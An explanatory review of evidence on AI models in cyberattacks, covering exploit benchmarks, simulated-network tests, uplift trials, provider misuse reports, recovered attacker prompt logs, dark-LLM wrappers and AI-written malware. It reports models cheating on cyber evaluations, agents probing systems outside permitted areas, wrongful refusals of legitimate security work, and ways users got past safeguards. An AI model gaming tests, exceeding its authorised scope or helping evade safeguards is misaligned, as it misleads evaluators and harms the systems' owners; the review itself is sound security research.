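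Providers also put filters around their models, so a test of the model alone can understate the protection. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for misuse. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. According to The Hacker News (2026), the classifiers stopped Fable 5 in an internal evaluation of offensive tasks, but the evaluators did not try to evade them. The result is a fair guide to what happens when somebody asks openly, but it doesn't measure how often persistent users could get past the safeguards.

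### Refusals of legitimate work

A model could score perfectly on every list of malicious requests by refusing everything, so researchers also count wrongful refusals. *PurpCode* (2025) used one set of 750 harmless requests for code that could look like part of an attack, and another of 589 short, harmless programming requests that contain alarming security terms. The researchers' own model, trained to reason about safety, answered more than 90% of the prompts appropriately. OpenAI's o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models refused more often.

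On the shorter set, an answer counted only if it was also secure, so a low score could mean either wrongful refusals or vulnerable code. Both sets leave out the harder case of penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. These testers may need a working exploit and would ask for it in the same words as a criminal.

Records of actual use include people doing security work, but an average over all sessions may not show how often safeguards interrupt them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. If 2% of all sessions involved security work and the safeguards interrupted all of those, the average could still be below 5%.

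Some of these interruptions are deliberate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity safeguards, but organizations have to apply for Mythos. A refusal test of Fable therefore measures the safeguards, while a capability test of Mythos roughly measures what those safeguards block.

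### Exploiting a known flaw

In 2024 Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois tested whether an agent could exploit known vulnerabilities. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of them. GPT-3.5, the open-source models and the commercial vulnerability scanners in the test exploited none.

The agent was given each flaw's published description. Without the descriptions, GPT-4's success rate fell to 7%. The experiment covered only 15 vulnerabilities, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4 could often exploit a flaw that had been described to it but could rarely find one unaided, so known vulnerabilities were the more immediate worry.

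Later benchmarks used many more flaws but differed in what they counted as exploiting one. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) points out that CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 vulnerabilities, counts a model as successful if it makes the program crash. A study of the Linux kernel likewise reported that models could trigger crashes using 56% of the flaws it covered. But a crash is only a proof of concept. To steal files, an attacker usually has to make the program run instructions of the attacker's choice, which is much harder.

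ExploitBench scores 16 achievements, from reaching the flawed code, through crashing the program, to running arbitrary instructions. It covers 41 flaws in V8, the component that runs websites' programs in Chrome and several other browsers. Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws against the version in use, which suggests how difficult this is. Lee and Brumley gave each model the source code, a short description and the official fix, and allowed it 300 rounds of thinking and action. The grading program used fresh random values each time, so a model had to demonstrate an achievement to get credit for it.

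The eight publicly available models reached the flawed code in nearly every case and often caused crashes. Only GPT-5.5 took control of the program, and for only one flaw. When Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's coding tool, it also used that flaw to execute arbitrary instructions. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not open to the public, executed arbitrary instructions for 18 of the 41 flaws. A benchmark that measured nothing beyond crashes would have missed most of this difference.

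Lee and Brumley left V8's normal protections on, as some earlier testers had not. A real attacker would still have to get someone with an outdated browser to open a malicious page, and would usually have to escape a further barrier that Chrome puts between web pages and the rest of the computer. But a determined attacker could continue past 300 rounds.

*ExploitGym* (2026) is broader, with 898 flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 193 in the Linux kernel and 185 in V8. Anthropic notes that all of them already have fixes. An agent succeeds only if it exploits the flaw that the researchers intended. This ensures that the test measures the ability to exploit a specific flaw, but a criminal could use an easier one nearby. Lee and Brumley also criticize the two-hour time limit, because some models got about eight times as many rounds as others in that time. A slow connection could therefore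 lower a capable model's score.

These results are from the spring of 2026, and newer models have done better. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had improved at finding vulnerabilities but was substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. By September, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 was well ahead of Opus 5 on nearly all of the company's cybersecurity tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, though academic teams designed several of them.

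Opus 5 had no special training for cyber tasks, so Anthropic thinks the model's skill at them probably came from general improvement. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sees the same trend. Training a model to program better may therefore also make it better at cyberattacks, even if its developer doesn't intend that.

### Attacks on simulated networks

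A single exploit is seldom enough to take over a company's network. An intruder might break into a website, find a password there, use it on a second machine, and continue until reaching something valuable. AISI tests whether models can carry out this kind of attack in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack safely.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step intrusion into a small company with weak defenses. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. On AISI's separate expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Both models could therefore do most of the individual expert tasks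 but still had trouble completing a long series of them. At that point no model had completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system.

This changed within months. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls, where the designers had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times and that an unrelated technical fault ended its 12th attempt. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in a row rule out a lucky break, but they don't prove that a model never fails, since one that succeeded 80% of the time would still solve all 12 about once in 15 series.

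The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 cautions that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The mistake probably doesn't explain the whole result, since GPT-5.6 Sol may have had the same head start and it wasn't enough.

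The missing security team matters more. In a real company, an intruder who tries hundreds of passwords may set off an alarm, and somebody may disconnect the machine. An agent in an unmonitored range has no need to avoid detection, so the test can't show whether it could. Criminals with plenty of targets can also tolerate failure. An agent that broke into only one company in five would be a poor tool for attacking a particular bank, but quite a good one for a criminal willing to extort a ransom from any company.

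Safeguards on the leading models also protect for only a limited time, because open-weight models catch up. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays at four to seven months, anyone will be able to download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's present abilities in the first half of 2027, though open-weight models may take longer to catch up on the hardest tasks.

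In the same month, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that exploits a gap in the test instead of doing the task will score too high. This is especially awkward for hacking tests, which measure the ability to find an unguarded way in.

### Remembering an exploit or working one out

A model that exploits a known flaw may be repeating an attack from its training data, or it may have worked one out. The harm to the machine's owner is the same, but a remembered exploit is usually one the attacker could have found online, so recall gives the attacker little extra help. Reasoning is more useful to an attacker in the days after a software maker releases a fix, before anyone has published an exploit.

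Benchmark designers can make it harder for models to answer from memory. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can tell if a known flaw in a borrowed component makes a particular project exploitable. It runs each agent in isolation and removes the project's change history, which might reveal the answer. Agents may search the web, but security experts wrote the answers and did not publish them. The researchers also checked whether the models had memorized relevant discussions and found no meaningful evidence that they had. ExploitBench's random values prevent a model from submitting a memorized result, but the model could still use a memorized method.

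A more direct approach is to use flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Suppose a model exploits 60% of older flaws and 20% of newer ones. It may be relying on memory for the older flaws, or the newer ones may be harder. Researchers could check by testing a second model whose training data ended after all of the flaws were public. If that model does equally well on both groups, the groups are probably equally hard, and the first model was probably relying on memory. If it also does worse on the newer flaws, difficulty is the likelier explanation. Any set of flaws soon stops being useful for testing new models this way, because developers train them on more recent text.

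There is some good evidence of reasoning. Anthropic quotes an analysis of ExploitBench which found that Mythos had used an exploit technique with no public information on it, although it is hard to be sure that the training data contained nothing relevant. The comparison between models also suggests reasoning. The public models had presumably been trained on much the same material about browser security as Mythos Preview, and had access to the same fixes, yet they mostly got no further than causing a crash.

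Zero Energy is even better evidence. AISI built the network and did not plant a route through it, so the models could not have read a solution. They may have remembered how to attack individual pieces of software in it, as a human expert would, but they still had to choose which pieces to attack and in what order, which is most of the work in a long intrusion.

### Whether a model helps the person using it

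Measuring uplift requires a controlled trial, which Europol's workshops did not include. The AI Security Institute commissioned one from RAND, an American research organization. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) divided 157 people, from novices to technical users, into two groups of about equal size. One group could use leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other had no AI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of steps making up a complete attack on a practice system.

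Overall, access to AI made no statistically significant difference to how many people finished. On the easiest chain, novices with AI were 18 percentage points more likely to finish than novices without it. For technical participants, the difference was 5 points. With groups of this size, the 18-point difference could be due to chance. If there were 40 novices in each group and about 30% of them finished, the margin of error would be roughly 20 points in either direction. The results are therefore consistent with either no uplift for novices or a large one.

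The two harder chains are even less informative because almost nobody completed them, with or without AI, so the trial could not have detected a modest benefit. AI helped novices most with the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices some basic skills and the motivation to keep going, rather than making them better at every step.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though neither result was significant. This comparison leaves out everyone who didn't finish. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, their slower times would have raised the AI group's average, so the real gain in speed could be larger.

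Safeguards also hindered the participants who had AI. Half of them met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured how much the models helped with their safeguards on, which is the relevant measure for someone using a commercial chatbot. It probably understates how much the same models could have helped without safeguards.

These results were already out of date when RAND published them in May 2026. In April, the researchers had given the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on two newer models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that showed no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process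 got stuck.

This follow-up had no human participants, so it is not an uplift study. But in the original trial, almost everyone who tried the harder challenges failed after working for up to eight hours, even with a chatbot. If a novice can now hand the whole task to an agent, the uplift on these challenges must be very large. The main remaining obstacle is installing the agent, and Sperisen and colleagues note that a chatbot can help with that.

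Sperisen and colleagues also argue that novices can probably exploit many unpatched systems already, or will be able to very soon. This is plausible but goes beyond the tests, in which each practice system had a solution and nobody was defending it. They say that future tests need active defenders, and that defenders may also be getting help from AI.

A November 2026 experiment in China found clear uplift among people who already had some skill. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with penetration testing experience and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by level of experience. They randomly gave one member of each pair access to Claude Code, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network. Experts checked each reported weakness and scored its severity from one to eight. The researchers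 also ran the agent alone on the same task once.

| Result | People without a model | People with a model | Agent by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of confirmed findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | 76 |
| Had a finding on the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Tested something outside the permitted area | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

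The person with the model had both the higher score and more findings in 18 of the 20 pairs, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. The size of the benefit is less certain. If we ignore the pairing, the difference in the share of people who got findings on the internal network could plausibly be about 25 to 75 percentage points.

The agent beat the average person using a model on both findings and score, but never got past the internet-facing machines. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and models could get further together than either usually could alone. That seems right for this model and network, but one run is little evidence about the agent, and GPT-6.2 Astra got through a whole simulated network without human help. The best individual score also came from someone working without a model, so access to a model did not erase differences in skill.

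Participants with the model made 505 attempts on systems outside the permitted area, compared with 8 by those without it. Four participants accounted for most of the 505, but even without them the problem was much more common in the group with the model. This is a serious fault for an honest tester, who could bring down a client's business. A criminal has no permitted area to stay inside, so the same tendency only raises the criminal's chance of being noticed.

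RAND and Yu's team probably got different results for several reasons. RAND's participants used chatbots and had to carry out the steps themselves, while Yu's had an agent that could act. RAND measured whether people completed an entire attack, but Yu's team gave credit for each weakness, which showed partial progress. Yu's team also deliberately chose a model that would rarely refuse.

Neither trial shows whether novices or experienced people gain most. RAND's estimates suggest that novices do, though not with any confidence, and Yu and colleagues tested only experienced people. A trial that gave current agents to both groups would help, but it would need harder tasks than RAND's, because everyone would look equally skilled if the agent could finish everything in an hour.

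*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one beginner who used an AI hacking tool for almost a year, and compared the beginner's result with those of 29 earlier contestants in a security competition. The study can't show how much the tool helps novices, because this beginner may be unusually talented and anybody might improve in a year.

Better trials are slow and expensive, and models change while a trial is under way. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on such studies and describe shared libraries of standard tasks and fixed versions of the test setup as emerging solutions. Researchers could then repeat a trial on each new generation of models without designing it from scratch. But even a perfect trial would measure what volunteers can do with a practice system, and criminals may want quite different things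 from a model.

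## Records of criminal use from AI providers, recovered prompts and forums

Most evidence about what criminals choose to do with language models comes from three kinds of record.

The first kind of record comes from AI providers. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can examine what customers ask, and they investigate and ban accounts that look malicious.

Attackers' own computers are another source of records. Coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex save a log of the user's prompts on the machine where they run. An attacker who leaves that machine open to the internet may expose the log, sometimes along with the finished attack tools and the stolen data.

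Criminals also advertise, trade and boast on forums and messaging channels. These posts help show what is on offer and roughly what people want, but sellers have good reason to exaggerate.

### What 832 banned accounts did

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorts the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do. The catalogue lists 14 tactics, which are an attacker's aims, such as avoiding detection or stealing data, and the specific techniques for achieving each aim.

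The team wrote a summary of each account's activity and matched it to the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques, and the median account used 16.

| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Any technique for avoiding detection | 84% |
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a victim's machine | 56% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 55% |
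| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program as it runs | 30% |
| Gaining higher privileges, or causing the final damage | 23% |
| Moving from one machine to another inside a network | 6.5% |

About ten times as many accounts used Claude to develop malware as used it to move through a network during a live intrusion. The balance shifted slightly in the second half of the year, when observations in the category that includes malware development fell by 12% and observations of looking up accounts on a victim's system rose by about 9%.

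Guru and colleagues' malware figure covers more than its name suggests. Their examples include custom scripts, automated management of online accounts, and ways to stop websites from recognizing a browser, some of which are closer to tools for fraud. The rows also overlap, so someone who asked for a password stealer that disguises itself and switches off antivirus software could appear in five of them. Because the team worked from summaries of each account, some entries may describe what a program was meant to do rather than something that happened to a victim.

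The 832 accounts are also only some of those Anthropic banned. The team chose accounts with enough detail to classify their activity, so people who asked for one malicious script and left are probably underrepresented.

### How Anthropic scored risk

Each account received a score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points were for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Up to 35 were for how much the model could contribute to the harm, with more points for interfaces that can automate actions. Up to 30 were for actual or potential impact.

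Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. Guru and colleagues summed them instead to catch incomplete cases. Suppose a user scores 25 for the first part and 30 for the second but has no known victim and scores 0 for impact. Multiplication gives 0, even if the user now has working malware, while addition gives 55. However, the total measures how worrying a case is and can't be read as the chance that an attack succeeds.

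The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The jump may also exaggerate the underlying change, because if many accounts score just below the cutoff for medium risk, a rise of a few points would push them all over it. The most common activities hardly changed over the year, which makes a dramatic shift in behavior less likely.

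Surprisingly, an account's technical sophistication was only weakly correlated with the rest of its risk score. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so skill accounted for roughly 8% of the variation (0.28 squared). Guru and colleagues conclude that the people who get the most uplift from AI are not necessarily more skilled.

The score doesn't fully support that conclusion, because nobody observed what the same people could have done without a model. The measure of skill is also uncertain, because Claude graded it from each user's prompts and use of tools. An expert who types careless, misspelled instructions might be graded as a beginner.

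Guru and colleagues point out that the ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for an agent carrying out most of an operation's steps by itself. This autonomy distinguished one espionage operation, which received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts.

### What OpenAI and Google have published

OpenAI's recent reports contain little about malicious code. The latest, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian propaganda operation. The eight case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, from February 2026, are mainly about scams and covert propaganda. OpenAI may investigate many cases and write up only a few, so we can't infer from these reports that people stopped asking ChatGPT for malware.

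The last OpenAI report with substantial malware cases seems to be from October 2025. One case, *Cyber Operation* (2025), describes accounts OpenAI banned that had sought help with password stealers, a program for controlling a victim's computer remotely, and features to avoid detection. OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminals because the users posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. OpenAI also banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts whose malware work resembled a known campaign against foreign embassies in South Korea.

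OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concluded that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from the company's models. That conclusion was reasonable given the cases at the time, but models have improved so much since then that it is little evidence of what attackers can do with them in late 2026.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes how government-backed hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia used Gemini in the last three months of 2025. They used it to write code, collect information about targets, research publicly known vulnerabilities, and work inside networks they had already entered. One Chinese group used it several days a week to fix its code and do research. Another had it analyze vulnerabilities and plan tests against specific American targets. An Iranian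 group used it to debug malicious tools and research ways of exploiting flaws.

Most of this is what any programmer does with a chatbot, and Google had not seen these groups gain a breakthrough capability. But Google could sometimes connect the requests to real attacks. One hacker used Gemini to look for particular email addresses, and soon afterward Google saw phishing messages sent to all of them. That link is much better evidence than a request alone, but in this case Gemini had contributed research, not code.

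Google's reports have varied in tone. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) announced a "new operational phase" because some malware had begun calling on a model while it ran. The February report found no breakthrough. In May 2026, the group described a move toward using models on an industrial scale. These statements don't strictly conflict, since attackers can use an ordinary capability very widely, but anyone who read only one could badly misjudge how much had changed.

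### Prompts recovered from attackers' computers

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the network equipment company's threat research group, published a study of prompt logs and related files from people using Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. A Talos researcher said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the users had exposed the files online through their own security mistakes. Talos calls the collection significant without stating how many people or logs it includes, so the study can't be used to calculate how common anything is, but it is useful for its detail on individual cases.

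Talos found people using models to write malicious software, to expand criminal businesses, and to search for vulnerabilities. These are some of the better-documented cases:

| User, as Talos describes them | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with little understanding of programming | Software to flood targets with traffic from nearly 2,000 Android TVs | The model built basic tools, then resisted further work |
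| Skilled bulk mailer, weaker programmer | A platform to test millions of old email addresses | It sent mail, but a check that proves who sent a message failed throughout |
| Intermediate intruder, weaker programmer | Automatic theft of passwords and keys through a known vulnerability | Data from 54 targets |
| Junior to intermediate security tester | Several attacks on websites, including password guessing | About 1.9 million guesses in one attack, none correct |
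| Chinese-speaking operator | Access to camera streams without an account, then control of a server | The agent found recordings but failed to take over the server |
| Spanish-speaking operator | Attacks on small apps inside Telegram, a messaging service | An agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users |

The password thief is the clearest example of a model helping someone attack a known vulnerability. React2Shell is a critical flaw in software that many websites use, and others had already published research and demonstration code for it. The attacker used AI to combine this public material into a system that scanned for vulnerable websites, broke into them, and sorted what it stole. The attacker had collected data from only 54 of the 9,180 machines on the target list, about 0.6%, but that is enough for someone who doesn't care whose passwords they get. Talos saw no sign of original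 vulnerability research. The evidence about the AI's role is indirect, because Talos recovered the attacker's standing instructions to the model but no conversations.

Models made many mistakes in these projects. The password thief's tools mislabeled vulnerabilities and had features that did not work as described. The bulk mailer's platform produced implausible statistics and a control panel that crashed, and much of the model's work was repairing problems that its earlier changes had caused. The bulk mailer noticed many of these errors because he knew how email should behave, but a beginner might have believed the statistics.

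Talos judged that safeguards gave little protection on any of the platforms. Models did refuse some requests, but in the Android TV case the model objected only after it had delivered the basic tools. When a model refused the Spanish-speaking user, the user switched to one without safeguards and got the work done quickly.

An investigator could easily have overstated the role of AI in one case. A Turkish-speaking attacker took over file-sharing programs that had weak passwords and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, with up to 582 connected at once. The attacker used AI throughout the server for maintenance and repairs, but Talos found no conversation linking a model to writing or deploying the mining tools, and it did not claim such a link.

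Some users may not have been criminals. Many companies pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and one person in the study had followed a company's written rules and collected more than 40 findings. Talos thought this person was probably a legitimate researcher. In other cases, Talos couldn't tell whether a client had authorized the work or the user had invented the client.

### Whether skill still matters

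Talos concluded that a user's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Novices produced tools that worked to some extent but could not improve them, while advanced users built systems that surprised the researchers. Anthropic reached nearly the opposite conclusion in its newest misuse report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, which says that attackers no longer need to be highly skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks.

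Talos studied people careless enough to leave their files exposed, which probably leaves out many of the most skilled. Anthropic wrote about the most notable cases it had found, so its report would include a lone amateur who broke into several organizations but not a hundred amateurs who gave up after an error message. Anthropic's cases are good evidence that some people can now do much more than their skill would once have allowed, but they can't show how often a novice succeeds.

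"Skill" also covers several abilities. The bulk mailer and the password thief were weak programmers, but they knew how to run a large operation and could recognize a bad result. The model supplied the programming they lacked. The owner of the Android TVs contributed much less and depended on the model for every repair. These cases suggest that models have reduced attackers' need for programming ability sooner than their need for experience with the rest of the work. The Chinese trial with penetration testers is consistent with this, since differences between people remained large even when they had an agent.

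That may not last. Most of the operations in Anthropic's September report used a model to carry out or coordinate attacks, not just to write code for them. All of the cyber cases involved models less capable than the company's best.

### What sellers of malicious LLMs deliver

Europol predicted in 2023 that criminals would sell "dark LLMs". Criminals now sell products of this kind, but some contain no model built for crime. The best-documented example is Xanthorox. Its sellers advertised it as a custom, private AI that could write malware and ransomware by itself, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, combined with free open-source tools.

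Programmers call such a product a wrapper, because it passes each request to somebody else's model and returns the answer. Google says that criminals struggle to build their own models and rely on mature ones. Training a good model is extremely expensive, and a seller can charge a subscription fee without doing it. But Xanthorox is only one product, so it doesn't show what share of the market is wrappers.

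A wrapper's quality depends mostly on the underlying model. The seller can add useful tools and may have found a way to get answers the model would normally refuse to give, but can't make it much better at programming. The buyer pays mainly for convenience and for an account in somebody else's name. The provider can also cut off the seller's access. Google disabled the accounts and projects it had linked to Xanthorox.

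Criminals also trade in access to ordinary models. An API key is a password that lets a program use a model, and the provider bills the key's owner for that use. Google describes a thriving black market in stolen keys, many of which thieves collect from poorly secured open-source AI tools. According to Anthropic, brokers buy stolen keys and pass them to resellers, who use each key until it stops working and then replace it. Stolen keys give criminals free use of a model and help hide their identity, because the provider's records show the activity under the victim's name. Anthropic reports that one politically motivated hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

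Buyers in this market get cheated too. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it called discounted access to Claude. It sent customers' requests to a different model, and the software it had customers install stole their Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Some of the customers may have been honest people looking for a bargain.

Advertisements are poor evidence of what a product is, let alone how well it works. Google found a tool whose sellers claimed it could create and run autonomous agents, but as of February 2026 Google had no evidence of anyone using those abilities in an attack. Google also observed steady demand for criminal AI tools on English- and Russian-language forums, which is more reliable evidence because it doesn't depend on any one seller telling the truth. Even so, people who ask about a product may never buy it, or may buy it and never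 get it to work.

The paid products also compete with free open-weight models, including versions that other people have altered to remove refusals. The Spanish-speaking user in the Talos study did not need a well-known criminal product. Sellers don't publish sales figures, so it is unclear whether dark LLMs have become the key business that Europol thought they might.

### Who is missing from the records

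A provider's records cover only its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. The Spanish-speaking user's first provider could have truthfully reported that its model refused, but only the recovered files show that another model then did the work. Similarly, Google reports that Gemini refused to build forbidden tools for one Chinese group, but Google may have no way of knowing whether the group got them elsewhere.

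The number of accounts used for crime is not a reliable count of the people behind them. One person may open a new account after every ban, while a wrapper such as Xanthorox can send many criminals' requests through a few accounts. When a criminal uses a stolen key, the account belongs to the victim.

Uneven detection can also skew the records. Suppose 100 beginners and 100 experts misuse a model, and the provider catches half of the beginners but only a tenth of the experts. Its records will contain 50 beginners and 10 experts, so beginners will make up five-sixths of the known offenders, although they are only half of all offenders. If the provider then gets better at catching experts, attackers will seem to be becoming more skilled, even if the mix of attackers has not changed.

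Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that the cases in its September 2026 report are not typical misuse. Models carried out or coordinated attacks in most of those operations, but in its other 2026 study, of 832 accounts, only 6.5% used Claude to move through a victim's network. Part of the difference may be real change, since the September cases are mostly later, and the two studies measure different things. But anyone who treated the September cases as a representative sample would greatly overestimate how many criminals run automated intrusions. Providers also have mixed motives, because reporting a disrupted attack advertises their vigilance and the power of their models, while reporting one they missed for months would make them look less vigilant.

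Private use of downloaded models is the largest gap in these records, because researchers learn of it only when an attacker makes a mistake or the police seize a computer. As these models improve, more criminals may move to them, especially if commercial safeguards get stricter. A provider could then report fewer malicious accounts while total misuse stayed the same or grew.

Providers and security companies could estimate part of what they miss by comparing records. Suppose Talos recovered logs from 50 malicious Claude users, and Anthropic found that it had already banned 20 of them. That would suggest a detection rate of about 40%. The true rate would probably be lower, because people who leave their prompt logs open to the internet are likely easier to catch than other malicious users.

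## Malware samples that show signs of AI authorship

Criminals who run a model on their own computers don't appear in any AI provider's records, but security companies may still catch the malware they release. An analyst then has to work out from the code whether a model wrote it.

### Signs that a model wrote the code

The most common clue is comments, the notes programmers leave in code for human readers. For *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Zorz (2026) interviewed Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at the security company HUMAN Security. She notices malicious scripts with a comment describing each function, often in the same format and sometimes with emojis. This is good practice in ordinary software, but she says malware authors don't work that way. She also looks for log messages (notes a program records as it runs) with a uniform structure and good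 grammar.

The security company Arctic Wolf wrote automatic search rules for signs of AI authorship, including tutorial-style comments, numbered task lists, and headings in the format that chatbots use. It ran the rules on several malware collections. Between February 2025 and February 2026, 22,331 files matched. Some contained the citation markers that DeepSeek's chatbot adds when it has searched the web, so someone had apparently pasted in an answer without reading it closely.

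Invented details can also suggest that a model wrote the code. Several of Arctic Wolf's samples tried to load Mimikatz, a well-known Windows hacking tool, as if it were a Python library, so they crashed before they could do any harm.

IBM used several clues together to judge whether AI had written Slopoly, a program that attackers used to keep control of a machine during a ransomware attack. According to VPNCentral's *IBM finds ‘Slopoly,’ likely AI-generated malware linked to Hive0163 ransomware attack*, the code had long comments, descriptive names and an unused function. The code also described the program as "polymorphic", meaning able to change its own code to avoid detection, but the program couldn't do this. IBM thought a fairly weak model had probably written it, but could not identify the model.

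### How the signs can mislead

Anyone can delete comments and emojis, and many programs lose their comments anyway when the author compiles them into a form a computer can run. Log messages may survive compiling. An attacker could also add these signs on purpose, for example to make a skilled operation look like a beginner's.

Another reason leftover placeholders are ambiguous is that people were copying public code examples by hand long before chatbots existed. Kaye still finds names such as "MyWindowClass" in malware, which suggest that the author took the code from such an example. A placeholder may therefore show only that the malware's author did not write that part.

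Legitimate programmers also use models, so a criminal who copies a component from a legitimate project may copy a model's comments with it, without having used a model. Some programmers also add emojis to their code themselves. Arctic Wolf's two general rules for emojis in code accounted for 30% and 9% of its matches, so a good deal of its count depends on a rather weak sign.

How much a sign proves also depends on how common AI-written malware is. Suppose that half of model-written scripts have tutorial-style comments, and 5% of other scripts do. The table shows what an analyst would find among 1,000 malicious scripts:

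| | 200 written with a model | 20 written with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written scripts with the sign | 100 | 10 |
| Other scripts with the sign | 40 | 49 |
| Chance that a script with the sign is model-written | 71% | 17% |
| Model-written scripts that the analyst misses | 100 | 10 |

Nobody knows the real rates, because analysts rarely find out for certain who or what wrote a piece of malware.

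Correctly identifying the model that wrote a piece of malware may still reveal little about the person who used it. Analysts used to recognize some authors by their habits and mistakes, but Kaspersky's experts warn in PrimeTel's *How AI is wiping cybercriminals fingerprints clean* that AI-written code lacks such quirks. Arctic Wolf likewise found that a state-sponsored group and an ordinary criminal can produce similar-looking code if they use the same model.

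### Three kinds of AI-connected malware

"AI malware" can mean malware that someone wrote with a model, malware that queries a model while it runs, or ordinary malware that uses the name of an AI product.

VoidLink is the best-documented example of malware written with a model. It is a large toolkit for secretly controlling Linux servers, with more than 30 add-ons for use after a break-in. The developer accidentally exposed the project's files, which showed that one person had probably built it with a commercial coding agent (Check Point Research, *VoidLink*, 2026). Its quality had at first led analysts to think that a team had spent months on it. The plans in the files described 30 weeks of work by three teams, but the program was running within about a week and had more than 88,000 lines of code. As a check, Check Point Research gave the plans to a model in the same coding tool, and it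 produced code that resembled VoidLink's.

Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the malware HONESTCUE requested part of its own code from Gemini while running, then used that code to download and start another malicious program. The request looked harmless out of context, so Gemini was unlikely to refuse it. Google suspected that one person or a small group was still testing HONESTCUE. By contrast, Larsen's *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* reports that Russia's APT28 hackers used PROMPTSTEAL, another program that calls a model, in live operations.

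Calling a model can make malware more flexible. PromptSpy, for example, is Android spyware that gives its operators remote access to the phone. According to WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, PromptSpy uses a model to navigate the screens of different phones. But the malware then depends on an outside service, and the provider can cut off its access.

Some of the programs that Unit 42 collected secretly mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. Their only connection with AI was the word "ChatGPT" in the file name, which was there to persuade people to open the file.

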